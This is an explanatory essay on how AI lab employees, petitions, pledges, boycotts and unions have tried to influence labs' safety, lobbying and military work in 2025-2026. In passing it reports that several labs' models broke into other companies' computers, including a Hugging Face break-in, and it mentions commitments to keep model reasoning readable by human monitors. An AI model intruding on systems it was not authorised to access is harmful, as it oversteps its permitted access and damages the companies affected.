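Brockman told staff of his decision before the July break-in and before about 100 Democratic campaign workers published a letter in September urging their party to refuse the group's money, so neither event can have caused it. The broader political backlash remains a plausible cause. Yildirim says the public had turned sharply against AI and data centers, and that association with Leading the Future was becoming a liability for candidates and companies. The payment was already overdue in the spring, so Brockman may have had doubts before staff criticism reached its height. He may also have disliked how the group spent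 his money.

Staff pressure was probably one of the main causes, but the concession was small. Brockman wrote only that he had no plans to give more "at this time", and Leading the Future had little need for the money. It received $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and in October it reported $34 million in cash across its network, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept. That was more than Brockman had withheld, and the election was only days away.

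By then the group had also achieved one of its main aims, the defeat of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. He lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June, after Leading the Future and a rival network had together spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him. Any staff victory over the second donation came too late to affect the first, which was already paying for campaigns like that one.

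### OpenAI's support for state bills

Employees told Curi that they had helped win OpenAI's support for the Illinois and California bills. The evidence is their own testimony and OpenAI's move in the direction they wanted. They have no message like Brockman's to support the claim.

OpenAI says that "what we're seeing in our own technology" drives its policy positions, which is partly compatible with the employees' account. Executives learn what the technology can do largely from their researchers, so a researcher who reports an alarming test result may change company policy without signing a petition.

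Other people close to the companies gave Curi a more political explanation. They said that once executives thought some regulation was inevitable, they had reason to stop fighting it and try to shape the rules. This explanation fits particularly well in California, where OpenAI endorsed the audit bill at the last moment. A company that expects a bill to pass loses little by supporting it late and can gain some goodwill. But a long argument between executives and staff could also have produced a late endorsement.

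The July break-in may explain OpenAI's position on legislation better in California than in Illinois. The Illinois bill was probably SB 315, which became law that month and requires annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If so, OpenAI had probably decided to back it before the break-in. By the time California's legislature finished its session at the end of August, the break-in had given OpenAI a strong reason to look cooperative.

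OpenAI's position on data centers also suggests that it may have given way on safety rules partly because many of its researchers cared about them. Yildirim reports that the company is backing a new group that will try to prevent local bans on building data centers, even though the public has soured on them as well as on AI. If OpenAI were only giving way to voters, it might have softened its position on data centers too. The comparison is only suggestive, because a ban on data centers would threaten OpenAI's growth far more than an audit would.

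The shift appears to go beyond two states. OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company was supporting two more bipartisan bills that would require independent audits of AI labs. Audits required by law would continue even if the researchers who wanted them left, so this change may last longer than Brockman's decision about his own money.

### Evaluators inside the labs

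The labs have also accepted some outside scrutiny that no law required. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give six people from METR access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, describes agreements with four organizations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

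OpenAI's safety staff had wanted to work closely with evaluators such as Apollo Research, and some had come from these groups. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers fired in October, had been a founding member of Apollo. The November agreements closely match what he and his two colleagues requested in their letter after the firings. But OpenAI had promised evaluators ongoing access before the letter was written, so the letter at most made that promise harder to abandon.

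Executives had several other reasons to let evaluators in. OpenAI had already brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and had promised independent audits in the accord with President Trump. Illinois will require audits in any case. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and may have wanted to reassure investors. The case for staff influence is therefore weaker here than for the canceled donation, even though employees asked for something similar.

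Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Its spokesperson later gave Mills a broader reason for looking inside the company: "Our responsibility starts in training and covers how we use models ourselves." The comparison is helpful but limited, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, while METR's staff are there with Anthropic's consent and can only report what they find.

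### Can a petition put pressure on executives who sign it?

None of these results resolves an obvious objection to *Pacing the Frontier*. A petition normally asks powerful people for something they would rather not give, but several of the most powerful people in the industry signed this one, and its request went to the US government. Amodei could sign without delaying a model or giving up a contract. Signing may even help executives, who can show worried staff that they agree and then blame Washington for the lack of progress.

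John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave one reply when he signed, writing that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. If most researchers at a lab privately want a way to slow down but each assumes that few colleagues agree, all of them may keep quiet. Once hundreds sign a public list, each can see the others' names and knows that the others can see theirs, so the next person to object takes less of a risk.

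The same reasoning applies between companies. In his comment on the statement, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A lab that would slow down if its rivals did needs evidence that they are willing, and their chief scientists' signatures provide a little. Schulman also hoped that labs would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. By September, according to Lehane, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together on safety for several weeks. Schulman wanted this kind of result, but the Hugging Face break-in gave the labs a reason to cooperate even without a petition.

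The statement's defenders can also argue that a public endorsement makes it harder for a company to change course. If Anthropic lobbied against tools for slowing AI, its employees could point to Amodei's signature, and reporters would ask him to explain it. This works only if people can tell when a company has reversed its position. Nolan reports that on August 28, a month after endorsing the statement, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. That did not break a promise, because the statement called only for the ability to slow down in the future.

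The signatures could do little to bind a company whose chief executive disagreed, as Meta's case showed. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed, but the company had never endorsed the statement, and Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta. In September he rejected calls for a coordinated slowdown, writing that every lab had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely at whatever pace that required. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe, and added, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would."

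Zuckerberg was answering Amodei's plan, but his remark also applies to the July statement. His position relies heavily on companies' fear of lawsuits, and that fear did not stop several labs' models from breaking into other companies' computers. But he was right that a lab can delay a dangerous model without waiting for a treaty. A petition could have asked each company to name the test results that would make it stop training. Fewer executives would probably have signed it, but employees could have checked whether those who did kept their word.

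## Should a worried researcher quit or stay?

A researcher can sign a petition and still work on making the next model stronger. Some critics tell lab employees directly that people who believe AI could kill everyone should stop building it. Many people who are just as worried reply that the labs would be more dangerous without them.

### What outsiders and former colleagues ask for

Some protesters have told AI employees outright to quit. In March 2026, after OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon, about three dozen people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters, chanted "Quit your job!" and chalked the words on the street. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a few people, apparently employees, walking in and out without meeting anyone's eye. An online post, *Do you work at an AI lab?*, makes the same demand. It includes a resignation email to copy and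 an offer of help for anyone who then has trouble finding a job. It also assures readers that they already see through their employers' promises, which one commenter thought would mostly irritate them.

Hunger strikers have left employees more room for choice. In September 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic's offices and called on its managers, directors and employees to stop their work at once. He told another striker the story of Sodom, which God agreed to spare if it held ten righteous people, and hoped to find "10 people of integrity at Anthropic", according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a similar strike outside Google DeepMind in London and ended it after fainting. In *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, he asked employees to do "everything in their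 power" to stop the race, which left them to decide whether that meant resigning.

Former employees tend to ask their colleagues for less than resignation. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI far more capable than people, resigned in May 2024 and urged the remaining staff to change the company's culture (Fortune, 2024). When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in 2026, he asked lab researchers whether they would put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Nolan read this as a call for them to quit too, but a researcher could also answer it by staying and objecting.

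### The case for leaving

The simplest reason to leave is to stop contributing. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, thinks most jobs at frontier labs mainly speed up the arrival of dangerous systems. Its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) includes research on more powerful models among these jobs, along with sales, marketing and human resources. It advises readers to avoid these jobs unless they have great trust in the company's leaders.

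Leaving can also make a warning more believable. Many outsiders suspect that labs talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He could therefore say that he had nothing to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. His announcement had more than 115 million views within two days.

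A sacrifice like this is good evidence that someone is sincere, but weaker evidence that they are right. Coxon told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it do so later. Other employees who quit have given the public even less to act on. After the resignations of February 2026, Tech Brew (2026) doubted that employees who left with vague warnings would be the ones to stop the companies.

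People who leave can usually speak more freely. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, left Google in 2023 so he could discuss AI's dangers without worrying about the effect on the company. Leaving may also help people think more freely. 80,000 Hours warns that high pay can keep people in jobs they believe they should leave, and that colleagues can gradually change a person's views for reasons that person would not endorse. One Anthropic employee thought their shares in the company affected their judgment far less than their social circle, their status and the pleasure of being in the know did. A skeptical reader answered that people don't notice everything that influences them.

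### The case for staying

Joe Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic in November 2025 despite believing that companies like it have a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. After almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, he moved to help design Claude's character and the principles it should follow. He argues in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that labs are unusually well placed to test for danger, share evidence of it and support regulation. He also favors restraining AI development, but points out that a pause mostly gives people time to learn how to make AI safe, and that someone has to do that work.

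80,000 Hours likewise recommends some safety and security jobs inside labs. Researchers there can study stronger models and use more computing power, and they know more about what the company is doing. 80,000 Hours doesn't think wanting to change the company's culture is a good main reason to join. It advises those who do join to save money, keep friends outside the company and stay ready to quit.

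A researcher who stays may still be able to speak publicly. Anthropic agreed that Carlsmith could write about AI without its approval, except about his own work there. He was less sure what to do about his shares, and decided to accept them for now while admitting that they gave him a conflict of interest.

Critics say that this sort of reasoning has drawn too many careful people into the labs. In a reply to *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, a forum post about the group's video channel, one critic argued that 80,000 Hours' advice gave idealistic researchers "a green light to go for the companies" and left universities with fewer people to criticize the labs or advise governments. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that one more researcher probably wouldn't much improve a lab's chances of avoiding disaster, and that a contract might forbid the researcher from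 taking any useful discovery elsewhere. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic employs a worrying share of the field's talent, but he joined because he thought the particular job suited him better than the alternatives.

80,000 Hours discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. This is a reason to check 80,000 Hours' arguments for safety jobs carefully, though its advice against most other lab jobs hardly serves Anthropic's interests.

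Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, made an unusually thorough attempt to influence the company from inside. In early 2026, he tried to stop Google from letting the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful purpose. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) recounts gathering about 250 signatures on a petition to chief scientist Jeff Dean and writing a 25-page proposal for contract limits and oversight. Demis Hassabis sent the proposal to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment of it. Google signed the contract in April without binding limits, and Turner left. He concluded that if worried employees could not win a single binding clause, their "seat at the table" was worth very little.

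That conclusion is too strong to draw from one case, in which the government was pressing hard in the other direction. Employees may find it easier to win a longer safety test than to stop a military contract. Turner's job also gave him some influence. He recruited 8 of the 18 Google DeepMind employees who signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The New York Times reported that the Google signatures added to some officials' doubts about relying on the company. He could not have signed as a Google employee after resigning.

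### If someone else would do the work

Lab employees often say that quitting would be pointless because the company would hire someone else. A simple formula helps to test this:

*Effect of leaving = work lost after replacement + value of the public signal − influence given up*

A positive result means leaving reduces the danger from AI. Losing the researcher's work raises the result if that work made AI more dangerous and lowers it if the work made AI safer. The numbers below are invented, and each point stands for a small, fixed amount of risk.

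| | Capabilities researcher | Safety researcher |
|---|---|---|
| What a year of their work does | Adds 100 points of risk | Removes 40 points of risk |
| How much of it a replacement would do | 80% | 50% |
| Work lost after replacement | +20 | −20 |
| Value of the public signal | +5 | +15 |
| Influence given up | −10 | −10 |
| **Effect of leaving** | **+15** | **−15** |

On these numbers, the capabilities researcher, who makes models more powerful, should leave. The answer depends mainly on how much of the researcher's work a replacement could do. At 95 percent, leaving would make no difference overall, and above that it would do harm.

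80,000 Hours doubts that replacements are usually as good as the people they replace. A company that offers someone a job presumably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, and it wouldn't pay such high salaries if it could easily find more people. The group also argues that people should avoid doing harmful work even if someone else would do it.

Replaceability has the opposite effect for the safety researcher. If a replacement could do all of the safety work, the total for leaving would rise to +5, and the researcher could leave with a clear conscience. The assumption that the work removes 40 points of risk is more doubtful. 80,000 Hours gives the example of training models on human feedback, which made them easier to control but also more useful, and so arguably sped up the whole field. If the researcher's work removed no risk on balance, leaving would again score +5.

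The formula leaves out what researchers do after they quit. A safety researcher who moved to an outside evaluator such as METR and removed 20 points of risk there would change the result from −15 to +5. One who joined a less careful lab might do more harm than the formula shows. For many safety researchers, the next job could matter more than anything in the table.

### Leaving together

A company can replace one researcher much more easily than fifty at once, because each additional hire comes from further down its list of candidates. A group's departure can therefore have a large effect even if none of its members would have mattered alone. But whoever quits first risks being the only one to leave.

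More than 600 Google employees signed a letter in April 2026 against classified AI contracts. Turner knew of only one person besides himself who left over the deal that followed, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. Others may have left too, but many more people were clearly willing to sign the letter than to resign.

A conditional pledge is meant to close this gap. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, would ask researchers to promise to stop advancing AI for a set number of months once enough people at every frontier lab had made the same promise. Nobody would have to act before then. During those months, researchers could take leave or work only on safety research. A website would publish how many had signed at each lab, without naming the labs.

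Employees often stay because they think their own lab is the most careful and don't want to hand the lead to a worse one. The pledge addresses this concern by requiring every lab to be covered, but that also makes it very hard to trigger. The labs include xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose staff could risk more than their jobs. One commenter estimated that the less cautious labs were only two to five months behind, so leaving them out would weaken the pledge's effect.

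The proposal's author argues that even a failed pledge would help, by showing governments that they can't rely on the industry to restrain itself. But after a failed pledge, companies could just as easily say that their own experts weren't worried enough to act. The author had not found a way to check that signers worked at a lab without exposing them to their employers, and was looking for someone else to run the project.

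*What if AI safety employees unionised* (2026) suggests instead that employees sign identical contracts promising to resign if their company crosses a stated red line, with an outside party deciding whether it has. The company would know how many had signed but not who. A weak red line would not persuade anyone to give up millions of dollars in shares, while a very serious one might not be crossed until it was too late. The author also expects companies to look for ways around the wording.

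Visas are another obstacle to either plan. Workers on the common H-1B visa have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. Nonprofits could sponsor them without waiting for a place under the annual cap, but would need real work for dozens of expensive researchers who might all arrive in the same week. A strike also carries risk, because American employers can permanently replace workers who strike over economic demands.

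Turner thought a large coalition would be easy to break. Google could offer its most senior members a $15 million bonus to stay, and the others, unsure how committed anyone was, would probably give up. He also believed the company would care less about losing 100 ordinary engineers than about losing a few stars, so he put most of his effort into persuading Dean. Dean signed the legal brief but stayed when Google made the deal. He left that August to start a company.

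OpenAI's staff avoided most of these problems in November 2023 because Microsoft offered them jobs, but employees who walked out to slow AI could hardly rely on another AI company to hire them all.

### What leavers went on to do

Former employees have made some of their clearest gains on the right to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo's stand against OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement and the 2024 letter on the right to warn both made it easier for others to object later.

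The departures from OpenAI's safety teams that year are harder to judge. OpenAI dissolved Leike's team after he and its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, resigned. By August, at least eight more researchers had left, according to Fortune (2024). This looks like the loss of cautious staff that people who stay are afraid of. However, OpenAI had reportedly refused the team much of the computing power it had publicly promised, so the team's members might not have achieved much by staying. Leike continued his safety research at Anthropic.

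Anthropic is the largest result of people leaving a lab over safety. Seven OpenAI employees left in 2021 to found it, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. 80,000 Hours credits Anthropic's 2023 policy of tying safety measures to its models' abilities with prompting similar policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A petition from seven employees would probably not have had that effect. But the founders also gave OpenAI a powerful competitor, and five years later Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he thought it was caught in the same race.

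## What happens when researchers refuse to build certain systems?

A researcher who objects to one project can refuse to work on it without quitting the company or leaving the field. Several groups of scientists and engineers have tried this since the 1980s, mostly over weapons, and two of them got much of what they wanted within months.

People who sign a petition ask someone else to act. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, for example, could carry on with their own work while the US government considered their request. A refusal is a promise to withhold something, such as the signer's code, name on a grant or presence at a laboratory. It hurts the target only if the target needs what is withheld and can't easily get it elsewhere. If 50 of the 60 people who can do a job refuse, the project may stop. But if 5,000 people can do the job, managers can replace those 50, and the refusal only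 generates publicity, as a petition would.

### The pledge against Star Wars

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a partly space-based defense against Soviet nuclear missiles that critics called "Star Wars". In the spring of 1985 the Pentagon began recruiting university scientists for it and soon received about 3,000 inquiries. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with a pledge, reproduced by the American Physical Society, "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They thought the program was dangerous and scientifically dubious. They also feared that the involvement of famous universities would make it look respectable to Congress, so they withheld their reputations as well as their labor.

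The pledge spread quickly among physicists. Physics Today reported that 53 of the 73 physics faculty at Illinois had signed by the end of September 1985, and *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* gives 42 of 56 at Princeton. By May 1986, according to Physics Today, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments.

Engineers were less united. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of the faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts. Most of the program's money went to defense contractors and government laboratories. In June 1986, scientists who worked or had worked in such places expressed "serious concerns" in a petition, *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986). They had more work to withhold than the professors did, but those still employed there could have lost their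 jobs, while a professor who turned down SDI money lost only a possible grant and kept a salary.

A refusal that works only if nearly everyone joins also puts pressure on people who disagree. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina urged "extreme caution" about pressing colleagues to join the boycott, although he was himself deeply worried about SDI's goals.

The pledge did not stop SDI, which ran until the Clinton administration ended it in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Congress repeatedly gave the program less than Reagan requested. The signatures showed legislators that many leading physicists thought the shield would not work. Members of the American Mathematical Society later voted, by 57 percent, to lend the program no support, as Shulman reported in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military*. This opposition may have contributed to the cuts, but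 Congress also had a large deficit and an arms control treaty to consider.

### The boycott of KAIST

Researchers who boycotted KAIST, a leading South Korean university, got an answer within hours. In February 2018 KAIST had launched a military AI center with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Korean media suggested that the center was working on armed quadcopters and unmanned submarines, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off*. In April, 56 AI and robotics experts from 30 countries announced the boycott, as TechCentral.ie reported in *Killer robot boycott ends* (2018). They would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its research until its president promised that the center would not develop autonomous weapons without "meaningful human control" (Crowder, 2018).

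The president gave that assurance almost immediately. Toby Walsh, the Australian professor who organized the boycott, first said some questions remained, then called it off on April 9.

The boycott could succeed with so few people because a university can't restore a damaged international reputation by hiring new staff. The boycotters' demand was also easy to meet, since KAIST could keep both the center and its partnership with Hanwha. KAIST told Times Higher Education that it had no intention of building autonomous weapons. The boycott therefore won a clear public promise but may not have changed any research.

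### The pledge against autonomous weapons

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute announced a broader pledge. More than 160 organizations and 2,400 individuals promised not to take part in or support the creation, sale or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill people without a human decision (Conn, 2018, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*). They also called on governments to pass laws against such weapons. The signers included Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis, Jeff Dean and, as an organization, Google DeepMind.

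Most signers of the pledge gave up little, because they weren't building weapons. The organizers had no particular company or government to bargain with, and the pledge included no test for whether a signer had broken it. The lack of a test became a problem in 2026, when Google and Musk's xAI agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose.

In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner argues that signers who stayed at Google should explain how staying fits their pledge, withdraw the pledge, or quit. A signer could reply that selling a general-purpose model is different from supporting a weapon, and that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run inside a drone. Turner thinks a company that agrees not to control how the military uses its AI is still responsible for the result. The word "support" is vague enough to allow either reading.

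Dean left Google that August. Turner credited him with honoring the pledge but admitted that no public information linked his departure to the Pentagon deal. Google planned to invest in Dean's new company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

### Project Maven

The best-known success came at Google in the spring of 2018. Employees had learned that the company was helping the Pentagon analyze drone footage in Project Maven. They asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build technology for war. According to press reports at the time, about 4,000 employees signed the request and about a dozen resigned. Managers postponed work on an "air gap" after nine engineers in the cloud division refused to build it. The air gap would have isolated computers from outside networks and helped Google win sensitive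 military contracts.

In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the Maven contract when it ran out the following year. Days later it published AI principles, pledging not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google would still work with the military in other areas, so employees got most of their first demand and part of their second.

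The immediate cost to Google was tiny. Managers had told staff the contract was worth about $9 million, in a year when Google's parent company took in about $137 billion. Leaked emails showed executives had hoped for as much as $250 million a year, but even that would have been less than 0.2 percent of revenue.

In October 2018 Google dropped its bid for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so the principles may not have been decisive. Turner cites a March 2026 New York Times report that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after the protest.

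The employees kept Google out of Maven, but they did not stop the project. Palantir, a software company that works closely with the military, took over much of the work, and Maven grew from a tool for analyzing video into a system for choosing targets and planning attacks. Researchers at Georgetown University found that it let about 20 people do targeting work that had once needed some 2,000.

### Why KAIST and Google gave way

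| Refusal | Who could grant the demand | What granting it would cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDI pledge | The president and Congress | A major defense program | The program ran until 1993 |
| KAIST boycott | The university's president | A public promise | A promise within hours |
| Autonomous weapons pledge | No single person | Different for every government and company | Signers disagree about what it requires |
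| Project Maven | Google's chief executive | One small contract | Google let the contract expire |

At KAIST and Google, the objectors asked for something narrow, one identifiable person could grant it, and that person's organization gave up little by agreeing. Four cases can't prove a rule, but the pattern makes sense because a leader who can end bad publicity without giving up much has little reason to hold out, and everyone can see whether a narrow promise has been made.

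KAIST and Google could give in easily because they gave up little, which also limited what the objectors won. KAIST's promise left most of its military research alone. Google's Maven contract was small, and the Pentagon could find another supplier.

### How Google returned to military work

Google's restraint on weapons weakened over the following years. In 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. On February 4, 2025, Hassabis and a colleague announced new AI principles that no longer ruled out weapons or surveillance, ending a written ban that had lasted less than seven years. Turner describes the new test as whether the benefits substantially outweigh the harms, which lets executives decide case by case.

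That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI service for its staff that ran on Gemini. It grew from 80,000 users to 1.5 million by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*).

Google had also made another revolt harder to organize. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said the company afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She told the reporter Beatrice Nolan, for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), that layoffs had also weakened employees and that companies now hoped AI might replace some engineers.

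### The letters of 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful uses" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Employees at Google and OpenAI then published a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own leaders to refuse the same two uses. The letter had more than 200 signatures when Axios reported on it in *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and nearly 900 by March 10, according to Fortune (2026). Workers at Amazon, Microsoft and other companies signed similar letters, as HCAMag reported in *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*.

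These letters were petitions. The signers asked their companies to refuse the Pentagon but did not promise to stop working if the companies agreed.

Sam Altman said OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), OpenAI wanted to enforce them by keeping its models in the cloud rather than on devices such as autonomous weapons, and by having researchers with security clearances track how the military used the models. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal the same day. It said the terms protected both red lines, but some analysts found wide loopholes.

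Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal. Altman later apologized for the deal, calling it "sloppy and opportunistic," and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Customers were canceling ChatGPT at the same time, so staff pressure alone doesn't explain the concession.

Google's employees tried again in April, when they learned that the company was negotiating to put Gemini on classified networks. More than 600 signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Their main argument was that Google can't see what happens on a classified network cut off from the internet, so it would have to trust the Pentagon not to misuse the model, as The Next Web explained in *Google’s AI researchers told management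 to refuse classified military work*.

Google signed anyway. Under the contract, Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Google can't veto lawful uses and must adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, seemed to include a guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance, though OpenAI had published less of its text. The letter eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military.

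Google employees wanted much the same thing in 2026 as in 2018, and Pichai still had the power to grant it. But refusing the Pentagon had become far riskier. It had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing its terms, and Google had much more government business to lose than in 2018. Pichai could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms.

The Pentagon also had more substitutes. On May 1 it announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, for AI on classified networks (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026). In August it added ChatGPT and Grok to its GenAI.mil portal (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). By September it expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks (Vincent, *DOD poised to move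 all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). If Google had refused as well, the Pentagon would probably have lost some quality and time, but not its access to frontier AI.

Employees may still have some influence over narrower projects. Turner notes that Google pulled out of bidding for a military drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. According to Curi, researchers at Anthropic made it harder for the company to compromise with the Pentagon after their dispute.

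### From personal refusal to a union

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, refused on her own. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she used sick leave and vacation days to stop working the day after the April deal became public. She resigned in October. She had joined DeepMind to work on electricity grids, so her absence probably didn't delay anything the Pentagon wanted.

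Her resignation did draw attention to DeepMind's employment contract, which she published and which barred researchers for life from disparaging the company. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the company is now considering changing that clause in existing contracts as well. As at OpenAI in 2024, publicity influenced the company's policy on criticism more easily than its decisions about what to build.

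Liguori's former colleagues want a collective right to refuse. On November 12, two British unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that handles union recognition disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot at DeepMind (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). The union would represent between 1,000 and 1,200 people. Organizers want members to be able to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially work on technology that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or spy on people. That would protect engineers who now have to choose between doing the work and risking their jobs.

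Management argues that a union could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, and British law gives it a strong case. When the committee forces an employer to recognize a union, the employer has to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays but can decline to discuss anything else. The union might still win a right to refuse by threatening to strike, because its members are hard to replace. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind worries so much about losing staff that it has had no layoffs in years. Liguori thinks AI companies could not withstand a strike, though she doesn't believe one is close.

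### Has anyone refused to build superintelligence?

Very few researchers have publicly pledged to refuse work on superintelligence or automated AI research. Some, like Jacob Coxon, have quit, but the large public statements are petitions. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, about 50,000 people signed a 2025 letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, which did not require them to give up any work.

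The conditional pledge in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* would be a real refusal, but it is still a proposal. Its author wants to start by asking researchers what would make them stop, since earlier surveys mostly asked how worried they were.

Such a pledge would be much harder to win than the Maven protest. Maven was a single contract that Google could drop while the rest of its business continued. Automated AI research is harder to separate from a company's other work, because an engineer who improves a coding model for paying customers may also be improving the model that will help train its successor. A company that gave up this work could lose its place among the leading labs, and no single executive could make its rivals stop too.

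So few people can train a frontier model that several hundred researchers across the leading labs could delay the work directly by refusing to do it. The thousands of professors who signed the SDI pledge could not delay that program directly because it relied mainly on contractors.

Researchers might also find a narrower demand easier to win. They could refuse to train models whose reasoning human monitors can't read, in line with the commitments Mikita Balesni was working on before OpenAI fired him. A lab could accept that demand without giving up any current product, although it might fall behind if models with unreadable reasoning turned out to be more capable.

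## What have campaigns to cancel chatbot subscriptions achieved?

Single subscribers are easy to replace, so consumer campaigns need either a huge number of participants or a lot of publicity. QuitGPT, a campaign to get people to cancel ChatGPT, began in early 2026 and became national news a few weeks later, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon. OpenAI changed part of that agreement within three days. Customers' anger probably contributed to the change, but the canceled subscriptions cost the company very little.

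### How QuitGPT began

In January 2026, public records showed that Greg Brockman and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that a loose coalition of activists started QuitGPT in response. The activists also objected that ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, was screening job applicants' résumés with a tool built on an OpenAI model. Screening résumés is very different from deporting people, but ICE was under fierce criticism at the time, and any connection to it looked bad.

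OpenAI called these gifts personal, as it had the donation to Leading the Future. It also said the company itself had never given to a super PAC, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). These statements did little to calm people who saw the Brockmans at the top of MAGA Inc.'s year-end donor list, about $5 million ahead of anyone else.

The campaign grew mostly on social media. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview by the whistleblower support group Psst.org, the organizers said their first Instagram post got 20 million views. The actor Mark Ruffalo shared the campaign with his followers. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman also promoted it, and the organizers followed his advice that a boycott should be narrow and easy. In *Quit ChatGPT* (2026), Bregman told readers that ten seconds of their time would be enough.

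QuitGPT isn't against AI. Its website recommended Claude, Google's Gemini and several small chatbots with stronger privacy, and warned people off Grok. The organizers said they would end the boycott when OpenAI's executives promised to stop donating to Trump and the tech industry's super PACs, and when the company refused to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI could meet all these demands and keep training more powerful models as before.

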